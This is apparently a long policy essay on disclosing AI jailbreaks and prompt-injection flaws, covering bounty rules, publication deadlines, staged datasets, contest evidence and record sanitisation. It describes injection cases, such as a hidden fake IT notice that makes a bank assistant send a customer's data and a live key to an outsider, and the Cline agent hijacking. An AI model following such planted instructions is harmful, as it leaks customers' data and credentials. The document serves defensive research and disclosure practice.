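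The Safety Bug Bounty requires a hijacking attack to work at least half the time. This keeps staff from investigating flukes, but a less reliable attack can still be dangerous because a thief can keep sending emails until one works.

A finder whose report has been accepted may still not know when to publish. Piao and colleagues found guidance on disclosure in 56% of the policies that mentioned AI and 50% of those that didn't. Their sample excluded companies that, like Harbour Lane, only put a chatbot on their website. Such companies are probably less prepared than those whose main business is AI.

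### One report for many recipients

To make reporting easier, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form based on their survey of twelve reporting systems. Between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. The security researchers among these experts tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had previously found.

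Nine of the twelve existing reporting systems allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations, but many AI researchers didn't know about these options. Recipients said it was critical to know whether a finder had already published a flaw or was about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about this.

Finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted detail, so the FLARE-AI form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows only the questions that fit the case. Finders first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops the ordinary submission and shows where to report the material instead, because possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime.

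For other flaws, the form produces a report in a standard format that software can process. If the finder names a particular model, the form suggests sending the report to its developer, along with relevant security teams, coordinators and incident databases. The finder can send it to any or all of them at once, or just download it. Finders can generate a report anonymously, which most of the surveyed systems don't allow.

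FLARE-AI has no public-release stage and doesn't store reports centrally. Finders therefore control the timing, and an intruder can't steal a library of unfixed attacks from it. However, nobody sets a deadline or chases a recipient who ignores the report, so the finder is left with most of the work a coordination centre might have done. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or quicker repairs. Their evidence so far comes from experts who tried the form, found confusing points and helped to fix them.

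### How long to wait

Without a deadline, a vendor can prevent publication by doing nothing. In November 2025, OpenAI's bounty rules required finders to keep details confidential until its security team authorised release. The team aimed to do this within 90 days, but a finder who had heard nothing by then would still have had no permission to publish.

In April 2023, the disclosure policy on OpenAI's website included the same 90-day rule. OpenAI has since shortened that policy, which by June 2026 simply directed finders to the bounty page for detailed rules. A separate policy from OpenAI (2025) covers assigning CVE numbers to software flaws. In it, OpenAI asks finders not to publicise a flaw while the company works on a fix, and promises to agree a timeline with them once a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place.

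Neither set of rules makes clear when someone may publish a jailbreak. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from both the main bounty and the CVE policy, but it offers legal protection for research on model behaviour only to people who follow the bounty policy, presumably including the confidentiality rule. A careful finder might therefore wait for OpenAI's permission to publish when no one there is working on granting it.

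Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, sets its own deadlines instead. It currently publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the team will cut the deadline to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

Anthropic is shortening the deadlines it gives maintainers when its Claude models find flaws in their software. It currently allows 90 days. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days if they are of high or critical severity and 45 days otherwise. Under Anthropic's policy, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. The company aims to share details with defenders when the deadline passes or a patch comes out, whichever happens first, but waits 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details.

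Both schedules govern ordinary software flaws, and neither was designed for attack strings. Anthropic's change also does not generally apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. Its reasoning is still relevant. Anthropic argues that the old deadlines were based on the assumptions that people fixed flaws at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. It now believes that AI has undermined both assumptions, because if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

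The point about rediscovery probably applies to attack strings too. People can already generate them automatically, and attacks often transfer between models, so someone else may well find a string close to the first. A long silence would then leave operators uninformed without keeping the attack from criminals.

The point about faster fixes applies poorly to machine-learning systems. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, found that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix only part of the problem, and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. Even for ordinary software, AI seems to have sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in open-source projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629 of them, about 12%. Some of those reports were presumably recent, so that share may rise, but the maintainers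 clearly have a large backlog.

So a 30-day deadline for an attack string would often expire before the weakness was fixed. The deadline makes more sense for the summary and for any advice that operators can follow without waiting for a better model. Harbour Lane could put a limit on automatic refunds in an afternoon. Publishing the string on the same day as the advice would pressure the developer, but it would also expose every shop that hadn't read the advice. Anthropic already makes an exception for software flaws that can be fixed only by changing a technical standard, and works out a timeline with the vendor. Prompt injection is more like those flaws than like a bug that a maintainer can patch in a month.

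### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic's deadlines vary with severity, but Project Zero sees no reason for that, arguing that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. A publisher might still want to rate the severity of attack strings, because if no complete fix is coming, the likely damage matters a lot in deciding what to release.

Developers have only recently started to agree on how to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed a scale because no common framework existed, and hoped it would let developers and governments discuss each jailbreak's risk in consistent terms. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the scale covers jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks and has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4.

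The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has since released version 1.0 of a shared framework. Kumari sets out its four factors in *Explained*. "Capability gain" is what a jailbreak lets someone do that they couldn't do before, and "capability scope" is how broad or powerful that ability is. "Ease of deployment" is how easily someone can use the jailbreak, and "ease of discovery" is how easily others could find and reproduce it. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026.

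The four factors can favor different decisions about publication. For example, a simple role-play that gets a model to explain a familiar kind of malware adds little capability, but it is easy to use and easy to discover. Its ease of discovery adds to the risk, but also means that secrecy achieves little, because other people will think of the same trick. Publishing a jailbreak that takes a specialist weeks to find and gets a model to break into company networks by itself could do more damage, because other people are less likely to discover it on their own. A single score that adds up the four factors would hide this difference, so a publisher should look at them separately.

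The framework also wouldn't rate the refund email. It covers jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, and the harm to Harbour Lane depends on what the shop allows its assistant to do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute had raised a related difficulty in September 2025, in joint work that the institute titled *From bugs to bypasses*. They use "safeguard bypass" to mean an attack that gets past a model's protections. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they asked how to judge a bypass's severity without knowing where the model is deployed.

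The two agencies broadly welcomed programmes that invite the public to report bypasses, but advised developers to prepare first. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that developers should already have mature security management and disclosure processes, since they might otherwise mishandle reports. They should also review their own systems and address any weaknesses they find before launching a programme. Participants need a clear scope, and staff need reports that are easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing them. The advice draws partly on the institute's experience judging the Gray Swan contest.

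The agencies warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left open how public such programmes should be and how companies could cooperate on attacks that transfer between models. They mainly advised on how to receive reports well, and didn't give finders a publication date.

### How 0DIN releases records in two tiers

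0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in generative AI, already uses a form of staged release. Thal (2026) announced in May, in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*, that 0DIN would publish its collection of public disclosures as a dataset every week. Most records contain only general information, while a smaller set also contains the attack.

| Field | Which records include it | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker |
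| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of flaw and affected model | All | Shows which models need attention | Shows where to look |
| Finder's name | All | Identifies someone with relevant expertise | Little |
| Summary of the risk and impact | All | Helps in deciding what to restrict | Shows what an attack could achieve |
| Triggering prompts | Approved records | Allows a direct test | Provides a working attack |
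| Model's responses | Approved records | Shows what a successful attack looks like | May contain the forbidden content |
| Versions for particular sectors | Approved records | Allows a more realistic test | Saves the work of adapting the attack |
| Detection signatures | Approved records | Helps to spot the attack in live traffic | Shows which patterns to avoid |

An operator can learn from a general record that its model has a certain kind of weakness, and can then restrict the model's tools or switch to another model. But it needs the triggering prompt to check whether its own system is affected. The model's response is also useful, because without it a tester has to guess what counts as a successful attack. However, if the attack made a model write dangerous instructions, publishing the response would also publish those instructions.

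The sector-specific versions are perhaps the part of the dataset that most helps both defenders and attackers. 0DIN rewrites a prompt to suit a medical or financial setting, for example, so a hospital can test its assistant with something that resembles a real request. But Cox worries about attackers making variants of published prompts, and these versions are variants the publisher has already made. Detection signatures partly compensate, because they describe patterns that may catch more than one exact wording, though an attacker can still study a public signature and write a prompt that avoids it.

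0DIN reviews each record before releasing it in full, but doesn't vet the people who read it. The fully detailed set is small, and Thal expects it to grow as more disclosures clear 0DIN's review, but gives no criteria for approval. Approval is effectively irreversible because the licence, CC-BY-4.0, lets anyone copy and redistribute the data if they credit the source. If 0DIN later decides that a prompt was too dangerous to release, other people will still have copies. Releasing only the general record leaves 0DIN free to add the prompt later.

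Each weekly export also has a timestamp and an identifier for the version of the publisher's code, so researchers can state exactly which edition they used. Neither proves that a withheld prompt hasn't changed since the finder submitted it. 0DIN could show this by publishing a fingerprint of the withheld file, known as a cryptographic commitment.

### Datasets that readers must apply for

A publisher can also control who sees the full records by making readers apply for access, as Khodayari and colleagues do with their web data. Hosting sites make this easy. On Hugging Face, for instance, a dataset's owner can require readers to request access, and can either review the requests by hand or have the site approve them all automatically. Automatic approval records who downloaded the data but doesn't keep anyone out.

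Manual review can work reasonably well for protecting the organisations in the records. Few people need the real web addresses from a study of injections, and a researcher who leaked them would risk their reputation and future access. Manual review is less reliable for attack strings. A string may be only a paragraph long, and one approved reader can paste it into a message. Attackers then have the string, and the review delays only honest applicants.

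Companies restrict access to testing as well as to data. Among the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, ten ran private bounty programmes whose scope only invited researchers could see. OpenAI's campaigns on biological risks require an application. These arrangements let a company study a dangerous attack with people it trusts, but outsiders can't easily judge whether it chose those people for their skill or because they were unlikely to embarrass it.

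Harbour Lane might struggle to get access under any of these arrangements. A dataset owner who looks for a university address or a list of publications would have little reason to approve a furniture shop, even one that runs an assistant the attack might work on. Vetting is discretionary, and the person doing it usually has limited time and is more likely to be blamed for a leak than for turning someone away. Publishing the criteria and giving reasons for refusals would help, as would a separate route for operators, who could receive a test for the product they run without getting the whole collection.

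### When the report goes nowhere

Critics of private reporting also fear that the recipient will bury what it learns. Connections to the developer don't necessarily prevent this. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that in his experience developers listen, but they dispute how severe a problem is, decide for themselves when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. He also says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

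Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case with a similar outcome, in which Boucher and his co-workers told several companies that invisible characters could disrupt their commercial language models. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies didn't introduce fixes at the time.

Government agencies can withhold findings too, even without a vendor's commercial motives. In August 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had completed but never published a study of a 2024 exercise in which outside testers attacked several AI systems. A finder who reports to a public agency and wants the findings published therefore still needs an agreed publication date or the right to publish independently.

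Fixed deadlines are a partial remedy, because publishers sometimes miss their own. About three weeks after Anthropic launched the dashboard that tracks its software reports, the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still undisclosed after the 90-day deadline. Anthropic later gave maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws already past the deadline. An extension can be safer when thousands of flaws are waiting for a patch, but a vendor that expects extensions has less reason to hurry, and users remain uninformed in the meantime. A publisher could partly avoid these problems by releasing the summary on time and delaying only the technical details.

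Operators who use the affected model are the people most likely not to hear about a privately reported flaw. OpenAI promises to keep a finder's report within the company and "relevant partners". Anthropic's bounty terms let it share details with third parties as needed to address a flaw. These terms allow the companies to warn operators but don't require them to. Confidentiality protects operators from attackers while the developer works on a fix. But if the fix is only partial, an operator that never hears about the flaw can't decide to remove a risky tool.

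A developer could write to the businesses that pay for its model, describe the kind of attack without including the string, and recommend limits on what their assistants may do. But if Harbour Lane bought its assistant from another software company, the developer may not know that the shop exists, and Longpre and Appel note that the many products built on a model are hard to catalogue. The shop would then depend on its supplier to pass the warning on, or on its staff happening to read a public summary.

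## Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

Releasing an attack string along with a public summary makes sense only if the string helps defenders more than it helps attackers. Attackers can copy the string or adapt it into variants. Defenders can use it to test their systems, train filters and work out which tools need limits. Any of these effects could be large or small, so evidence about only one of them can't show which side benefits more.

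Miessler claims that sharing information about attacks helps defenders more than attackers, based on a review he had his AI system carry out. He calls the results "mixed" but thinks they definitely pointed that way. According to his notes, the system ran at least 64 AI agents, 32 for each side of the argument, in roles such as engineer, penetration tester and intern. They examined 24 claims per side about offensive security tools in general. An exercise like this can turn up good arguments, but it doesn't measure attacks before and after a publication. Researchers have made that measurement for ordinary software.

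### Attacks on software before and after disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, used data that the antivirus company Symantec had collected, with consent, from 11 million computers. Nobody can recognise an attack on an unknown flaw while it is happening, so they looked for past attacks on flaws that had since become public. They took publicly catalogued flaws in Windows and Windows programs, identified the malware that exploited each one, and gathered the hashes of the malicious files that Symantec's products had detected. They then searched a record of some 300 million downloaded files for the date each malicious file first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, attackers had been using the flaw in secret.

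Bilge and Dumitras found 18 such flaws. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the 18 flaws were used against fewer than 1,000 computers in the data. After disclosure, Symantec recorded between 183 and 85,000 more malicious files per day exploiting these flaws. Some of these files may have been old exploits in new packaging, but they doubt that repackaging alone explains increases of up to 100,000-fold. They think criminals were building proven exploits into other malware. They also looked at how soon attackers began exploiting flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011, and found exploits for 42% within 30 days of disclosure.

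So attackers seem to watch disclosures closely. However, the 100,000-fold figure counts distinct files, and the number of victims may not have risen with it. Before disclosure, antivirus products had no signature for the exploit and users had no patch. The Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines in that period and went undetected for more than two months. After disclosure there were far more malicious files, but defenders could block many of them. Bilge and Dumitras present the increase as evidence to consider when judging full disclosure, but they don't claim it shows that disclosure did more harm than good.

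The study also doesn't isolate the effect of publishing a working attack. It compares the periods before and after the date a flaw became public, whether or not anyone released exploit code that day. Attackers already had working exploits for all 18 flaws, so other criminals could have copied those instead of anything a researcher wrote.

Attackers may also become active before an announcement. GreyNoise, a firm that runs sensors across the internet, recorded 104 surges of activity aimed at particular vendors' network equipment over 103 days. Of these, 68 preceded the disclosure of a flaw in the same vendor's products, by a median of 11 days. For one severe Cisco flaw, the first of eight surges came 39 days before disclosure. The firm matched surges to flaws by vendor, so some surges may have targeted something else. Even so, a researcher who compared only the week before an announcement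 with the week after could blame the announcement for a rise that had already begun.

### Why attack strings may behave differently

Disclosure helps defenders of ordinary software largely because they can install a patch, which makes each patched computer safe from that exploit. But Bilge and Dumitras cite a study by the security firm Secunia in which only 65% of a set of Windows flaws had patches available on the day of disclosure, and other research showing that attackers keep exploiting many flaws long after a patch comes out. Prompt injection has no equivalent patch, so disclosure probably helps defenders less. It may also help attackers less, if Bargury is right that no single prompt is as valuable as a rare exploit.

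The 18 flaws are also far from a random sample. Attackers had already chosen to exploit them, mostly in very popular Microsoft and Adobe products, and Symantec had recognised the malware. The method missed about eight known cases a year, including targeted attacks and attacks through web pages. Attacks can increase 100,000-fold when the public learns of a flaw that criminals already value. An attack string that works occasionally on one model would presumably attract much less interest.

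### A contest with two rounds

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that provides something closer to a before-and-after comparison in AI. Contestants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send an email that its user hadn't asked for. The user had asked it to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. To succeed, a contestant's email had to be among those the assistant read, get past any detector, and trigger the sending tool with the right recipient and content. Contestants knew which defences they faced, and learned after each attempt which of these steps had worked.

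| | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025 | 13 March to 17 April 2025 |
| New participants | 621 | 218 |
| Submissions | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| Combinations of task, model and defence | 40 | 24 |

About 3,000 submissions in the first round, less than 1%, completed every step. In the second round, nobody successfully attacked the model GPT-4o mini when all the defences protected it at once.

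The organisers had used the first round's attacks to prepare for the second. They built a blocklist from the successful attacks, and it also caught sentences about as similar to a known attack as a machine-written paraphrase would be. Another defence was a "judge", a language model told to look for injections. The organisers showed a model the attacks that had fooled the judge and had it write better instructions for the judge.

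But Abdelnabi and colleagues also updated a commercial text classifier, put newer models into another detector, added warnings to the assistant's system prompt and stripped out special formatting markers at the same time. They therefore say they can't determine how much each change contributed to the lower success rate. The second round was also three weeks shorter, drew fewer new people and used only two of the four tasks.

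The attackers had also improved between rounds, so weaker attacks don't seem to explain the fall. When the organisers ran the original text classifier on attacks that had triggered the tool, it caught 60% of those from the first round but only 43% of those from the second.

When they justify releasing the data, Abdelnabi and colleagues mention the second-round result as a sign of the data's value to defenders. The result only weakly supports publication, because the organisers already had the attacks and could have built the same blocklist without showing them to anyone else. The contest better supports giving attack data to the people who run defences.

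Public release has a clearer benefit in testing. On earlier benchmarks, which rely on a few templates, fewer than 5% of attacks had succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The contest's emails succeeded 32% of the time. As in the NIST experiment, the older attacks had made the system look much safer than it was, and outsiders could discover this only because they had access to more varied attacks.

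Turning the strings into a filter is harder. Many of the winning emails read like ordinary office messages, and Abdelnabi and colleagues advise against matching new text to known templates. A combination of detectors caught 99.8% of the first-round attacks that had triggered the tool, but a similar combination wrongly flagged 10% of 1,000 genuine emails from Enron. If Harbour Lane's assistant refused one customer email in ten, the shop would probably switch the filter off.

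### What a published string saves an attacker

The contest also gives a rough idea of how hard it is to find a first working string. Teams that eventually beat a particular set-up failed an average of 89 times against the text classifier and 506 times against the judge before their first success. The number of failures varied enormously, and the averages leave out teams that never succeeded. They also understate the work involved, because teams often reused a strategy they had developed on another set-up.

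An attacker with a published string that still worked could skip those attempts. How much that matters depends on what happens when an attempt fails. Contestants faced no penalty for failure and got detailed feedback, so they could keep trying. Someone sending 500 suspicious emails to Harbour Lane would get much less feedback and might be blocked after the tenth. A published string is therefore likely to help attackers most against operators who watch for failed attacks, because those operators make it hard to find a string by trial and error.

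Copied attack strings can keep working for some time, including on models their writers never attacked. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest emails, unchanged, against models the contest hadn't used. The emails succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 23% against GPT-5 set to high reasoning. These rates aren't comparable with the contest's figure of under 1%, because in the replay an attack only had to trigger the tool.

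The attacks were not very hard to adapt either. The same emails made a simulated coding agent misbehave 37% of the time. When the researchers had a language model rewrite successful attacks for new goals, the new versions got an assistant to upload a file 28% of the time and to delete calendar entries 45% of the time. Both tests used GPT-4o.

They then tried generating attacks from general descriptions. GPT-5.4 sorted the successful second-round attacks into 12 families of technique and wrote 500 new prompts from descriptions of those families. Without any trial and error, 90 of the prompts worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against the stronger GPT-5.2. This partly supports Cox's view that a collection of attacks is a good starting point for making more.

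The experiment lacks a comparison with a model that writes 500 attacks without seeing the contest's results. If that model also produced about 90 that worked, the collection would have given attackers almost no help, as Miessler would expect. If it produced only five, Cox's worry would look much more serious. The experiment also suggests that withholding exact strings may not be enough, since a detailed enough description of a technique can help someone write new attacks.

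### One more string among 444,498

Attackers looking for a starting point already have many published attacks to choose from. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) merged twenty public datasets, including the email contest's, removed exact duplicates, and released the remaining 444,498 distinct attack instructions as a single collection. Publishing one more instruction would increase that total by about 0.0002%.

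A new string may matter more than that number suggests. In the two contests with reported success rates, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal. An attacker who downloads the whole collection therefore gets a huge number of failures, many of them near-duplicates from the email contest. A new record can show that a particular wording works on a particular product now. This helps both attackers and operators who use that product, but it becomes less useful as the developer updates the model.

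A string can also be new in the way it works. Damianakis and Psounis sort attacks by how the text gets the model to comply, for example by imitating a message from a trusted part of the system, giving a false reason to help, or hiding the instruction in another language. Their scheme, PIAtlas, has six broad classes divided into 34 techniques. They labelled 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks and found that 77% used only one or two of the six classes. They also checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes, and none required a seventh class.

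This qualifies Cox's point about nearly infinite variants. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10²⁵⁰ different sequences of 50 tokens, so nobody could list every possible attack. But the attacks people write mostly combine a fairly small number of tricks. Damianakis and Psounis suspect that rewording can easily turn one attack into another that uses the same trick, but rarely into one that uses a different trick.

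Publishing another example of a familiar trick may change little for attackers or defenders. The first published example of a new trick could help attackers produce many variants, but it could also show defenders a weakness that their tests had missed. Staged release is most useful for new tricks, because it gives developers and filter makers time to study them before everyone else sees them.

The idea is still a conjecture. Damianakis and Psounis found that software could partly group attacks by trick from the text alone, with its groups matching their labels about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. But that doesn't show how easily an attacker can move from one successful string to another. A publisher also can't always tell whether a trick is new, because the largest collections of attacks are private. For example, the security company Lakera has logs of more than 40 million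 submissions from its prompt-hacking game, Gandalf.

### Reuse against real products

Contests can show that old strings still work, but not that criminals use them. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) offers some evidence from its own chatbot, Gemini, describing jailbreak attempts as basic and "based on publicly available prompts". Computer Weekly reports that Google saw a "handful" of such cases, including one in which a state-backed group copied public prompts into Gemini. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, the public prompts failed, and the attackers found no new techniques.

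So some attackers copy published strings, at least for jailbreaks. The same evidence suggests that copying may not help much against a large developer that can also collect public jailbreaks. It applies less to a small operator that runs an older model and has nobody assigned to follow the latest attacks.

Other attackers don't seem to need a library of published attacks. A later report from Google describes people posing as students or researchers to get restricted information from AI systems, a pretext anyone could invent. Google (2026) said in February that it had not observed direct attacks by advanced state-linked groups on leading models or generative AI products. That statement covers only one kind of attacker, and only the activity Google could see.

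Decoy systems, which imitate real targets and record what visitors do, also provide evidence. *First Public Confirmation of Threat Actors Targeting AI Systems* (mbgsec, 2026), a post on Bargury's blog, discusses records from GreyNoise's decoys. Over eleven days beginning on 28 December 2025, two IP addresses opened 80,469 sessions and probed at least 73 model endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a model. GreyNoise had previously seen both IP addresses exploiting known software flaws.

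The visitors asked harmless questions, such as which model was answering. They also asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a test of AI models that had spread widely on social media. They had evidently picked up this question from public sources, but they used it to find out what they had reached. The records show attackers looking for AI systems to exploit, but not reusing a published attack.

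A few templates dominate the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in web pages, so people are probably copying wording from somewhere. But nobody can tell whether a researcher's publication started the copying or recorded it without knowing when each page first carried the text.

The case of Cline, an AI coding tool, shows how easily dates can mislead. Cline's maintainers used an AI agent to sort problem reports filed on GitHub. Khan explains in *Clinejection* that the agent had a broad set of tools and started whenever someone opened a report. He disclosed the weakness publicly on 9 February 2026. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an unknown person exploited it eight days later to release an unauthorised version of Cline that installed another AI agent on users' machines.

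It is unclear whether the intruder learned the attack from Khan's post, although the timing suggests it, since the unauthorised release came eight days later. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the intruder reportedly used prompt injection to obtain publishing credentials, and then released the software with an access token that was still valid. The intruder could have obtained that token before Khan published anything. Bargury and Raptor (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, date the vulnerable set-up to 21 December and Khan's private report to 1 January. They also consider the evidence consistent with a research demonstration, partly because the added software was not malware. To blame publication, an investigator would need to know when the intruder first had the attack and where it came from.

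In August 2025, Bargury wrote on the same blog that attacks his team had demonstrated on Microsoft Copilot a year earlier still worked, and also worked on Gemini. OpenAI and Microsoft had fixed newer problems he reported in ChatGPT and Copilot Studio, at least enough that the original injections no longer worked. This is his own account of his own tests, but it suggests that vendors can leave an attack unfixed for a year after a public demonstration has shown attackers how it works.

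### How to measure the effect

A publisher could answer much of this question by releasing attack strings in a random order and watching what attackers do. For example, if it already intended to make 200 strings public, it could publish summaries of all of them, release the exact text of 100 chosen at random, and withhold the rest for six months. The choice should be random because a publisher using its own judgement would probably release the safest strings first, which would make publication look safer than it is. Similar strings should stay in the same group, since otherwise an attacker could turn a released string into a withheld one by changing a few words.

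Developers would search their traffic for both groups of strings, and researchers would set up decoy assistants similar to the ones that shops like Harbour Lane use. They would need several months of records from before the release, because GreyNoise saw activity rise well before software disclosures. They would count exact copies separately from close variants. Variants would be the hardest to count, because a tool that recognises one style of rewording can miss another. If the withheld strings also began to appear in attacks, that would suggest attackers were finding them independently.

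Counting attacks alone would not be enough. Suppose shops receive 1,000 attack emails a month and 2% succeed, producing 20 fraudulent refunds. After publication, attack emails rise to 5,000 a month, but shops that have tested the string add better checks and the success rate falls to 0.3%, so fraudulent refunds fall to 15. The researchers would therefore need to count successful attacks separately for shops that acted on the string and shops that never saw it. All 15 refunds might come from the second group, which could be losing more money than before.

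## How to remove prompts, credentials and identities from a record

Before releasing a record, even only to vetted researchers, a publisher has to sanitise it by removing or replacing the parts that could harm or identify someone. This is slow because the same name or key tends to appear in several places, and one missed copy can still expose it.

### One record before and after cleaning

Suppose an invented bank, Tarn Valley, has an assistant that answers support emails. It can search customer accounts and send messages. A finder testing it with the bank's permission emails an ordinary question about a mortgage statement. At the end of the email, the finder hides a fake notice from the bank's IT desk, with instructions for the assistant to test the customer search and email the complete result to an outside address.

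The assistant does both. A fault in the search tool adds the tool's access key to every result, so the outgoing email contains a real customer's name and a working key. The table shows the record as the finder saved it and as it might look after cleaning.

| Part of the record | As saved | After cleaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Tarn Valley Bank, support desk in Kelby | A retail bank |
| Time | 10 March 2026, 09:42 | First half of 2026 |
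| Model | Developer, model and version | Unchanged |
| System prompt | 900 words, with complaint rules, a fraud manager's name and an internal phone number | Two sentences by the finder: the assistant answers a bank's support emails, and it may search accounts and send email without approval |
| Hostile email | The mortgage question and the hidden notice, which names Tarn Valley and gives the finder's address | The same wording, with BANK-1 and EMAIL-1 in place of the name and address |
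| Tool definitions | tarnvalley_customer_search; send_email | customer_search; send_email |
| Search result | Ines Calder, her account number and the live key | CUSTOMER-1, ACCOUNT-1 and KEY-1 |
| Tool call | An email to the finder with the name and key | An email to EMAIL-1 with CUSTOMER-1 and KEY-1 |
| Final reply | A note that the test worked and Ms Calder's record came up | The same note, with CUSTOMER-1 |
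| Attachments | A screenshot with the bank's logo; an encoded copy of the email | A typed transcript; no encoded copy |

Another bank could still learn from the cleaned version that hidden text in an email triggered a search and then a message to a stranger. The bank could check whether its own search tool prints keys. If the hidden notice might work elsewhere, the finder could give the cleaned version to vetted readers and describe the notice in the public summary.

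### Listing the items and revoking the keys

The finder starts by reading the whole record and listing every sensitive item and everywhere it appears. Some sensitive items look harmless, such as a tool's name or the format of a customer reference. A web address can also be a credential, because some addresses let anyone who has them post messages or log in. The list is as sensitive as the record, so it belongs in the same encrypted storage. Pasting either into an online service for help with redaction would create another copy that the finder doesn't control.

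Before editing anything, the finder tells Tarn Valley about the key so that the bank can revoke it, making the service reject it from then on. Deleting the key from the text doesn't disable it, because copies remain in the outgoing email, the assistant's logs and perhaps the developer's servers, and any of them would still open the customer database. The bank should repair the search tool before giving it a new key, or the new key will leak in the same way. It should also check its logs for anyone else who used the old one. The finder shouldn't test the key, but can ask the bank to confirm that it no longer works.

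Joe Leon of Truffle Security measured how many working keys people leave in public text. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how the company used TruffleHog, its scanner for secrets such as keys and passwords, to search the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. In 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages, TruffleHog found 11,908 secrets that still worked. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. Despite the title, Leon had no access to any of DeepSeek's own data collections.

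About 63% of those secrets appeared on more than one page, and a single key for the service WalkScore appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Revoking that key would have made every copy useless, while editing one page would have left the others working. The most common secrets were keys for Mailchimp, a bulk email service. The scan found nearly 1,500 of them, and a thief could use one to send fraudulent messages in a company's name.

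A publisher with a large collection may not be able to reach every operator whose key appears in it. Truffle Security would have had to warn almost 12,000 website owners. Most of them, in Leon's view, didn't understand how their sites had been set up, and they might have mistaken a warning for spam. The company instead contacted the vendors whose users were most affected and helped them revoke or replace several thousand keys. The publisher of an attack collection could do the same by grouping its keys by the service that issued them. Many other keys may have kept working, however, so a publisher should hold back any record containing a key that nobody has confirmed as revoked.

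A key that no longer works still has to be removed from the text because it can identify its owner. Leon noticed that some software firms use one key on several clients' websites, which makes it easy to identify their clients. If Tarn Valley bought its search tool from such a firm, a reader could search an old web archive for the key and identify the bank, or at least its supplier.

### Replacing names, places and dates

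The finder replaces each item with a placeholder that shows its type and stays the same throughout the record. For example, CUSTOMER-1 replaces every mention of Ines Calder, including "Ms Calder" and any misspellings. If the finder used identical black bars instead, a reader couldn't tell that the search result and the outgoing email contained the same key, which is the evidence that the assistant leaked it.

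A realistic false name would make the record read more naturally, but it might belong to a real person, and readers could mistake it for the original name. A placeholder such as CUSTOMER-1 may stop the attack from working, because a model may respond differently to it than to a person's name.

A placeholder made by hashing a customer's name or account number can reveal the original. Anyone can hash a list of common names and look for a match, and an ordinary computer can quickly try all 100 million possible values of an eight-digit account number. Numbering the items in order of appearance avoids this, provided that the finder destroys the list linking placeholders to the originals or stores it separately.

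A publisher with many records also has to decide whether a label such as BANK-1 refers to the same bank in all of them. Consistent labels let researchers see that one bank kept making the same mistake, but they also let readers combine clues from different records to try to identify the bank. Restarting the numbering in each record is safer for the bank. The publisher could still state in the summary that several records came from one operator, without saying which ones.

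Places and dates need broader replacements. Kelby might have only one bank with a support desk, so the cleaned record omits the town. Someone could match the exact time to an outage notice or a customer's complaint on social media, so the record gives only the half-year. That prevents most matches and still shows roughly how old the attack is.

Dates can be exact when they don't point to an operator. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) gives its prompts only in abstract form but names the models tested and dates the tests to between 20 August and 10 September 2025. Schwarz reached the commercial models directly through their developers' programming interfaces, so no operator, such as a bank or shop, was involved. He gives the model versions because other people need them to reproduce the results, and the Tarn Valley record can keep its model's version for the same reason. But if the developer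 offered that version for only two weeks, naming it also narrows the date to those two weeks. The finder would then have to choose between giving the version and hiding the date, or put the version only in the restricted copy.

### Replacing the system prompt

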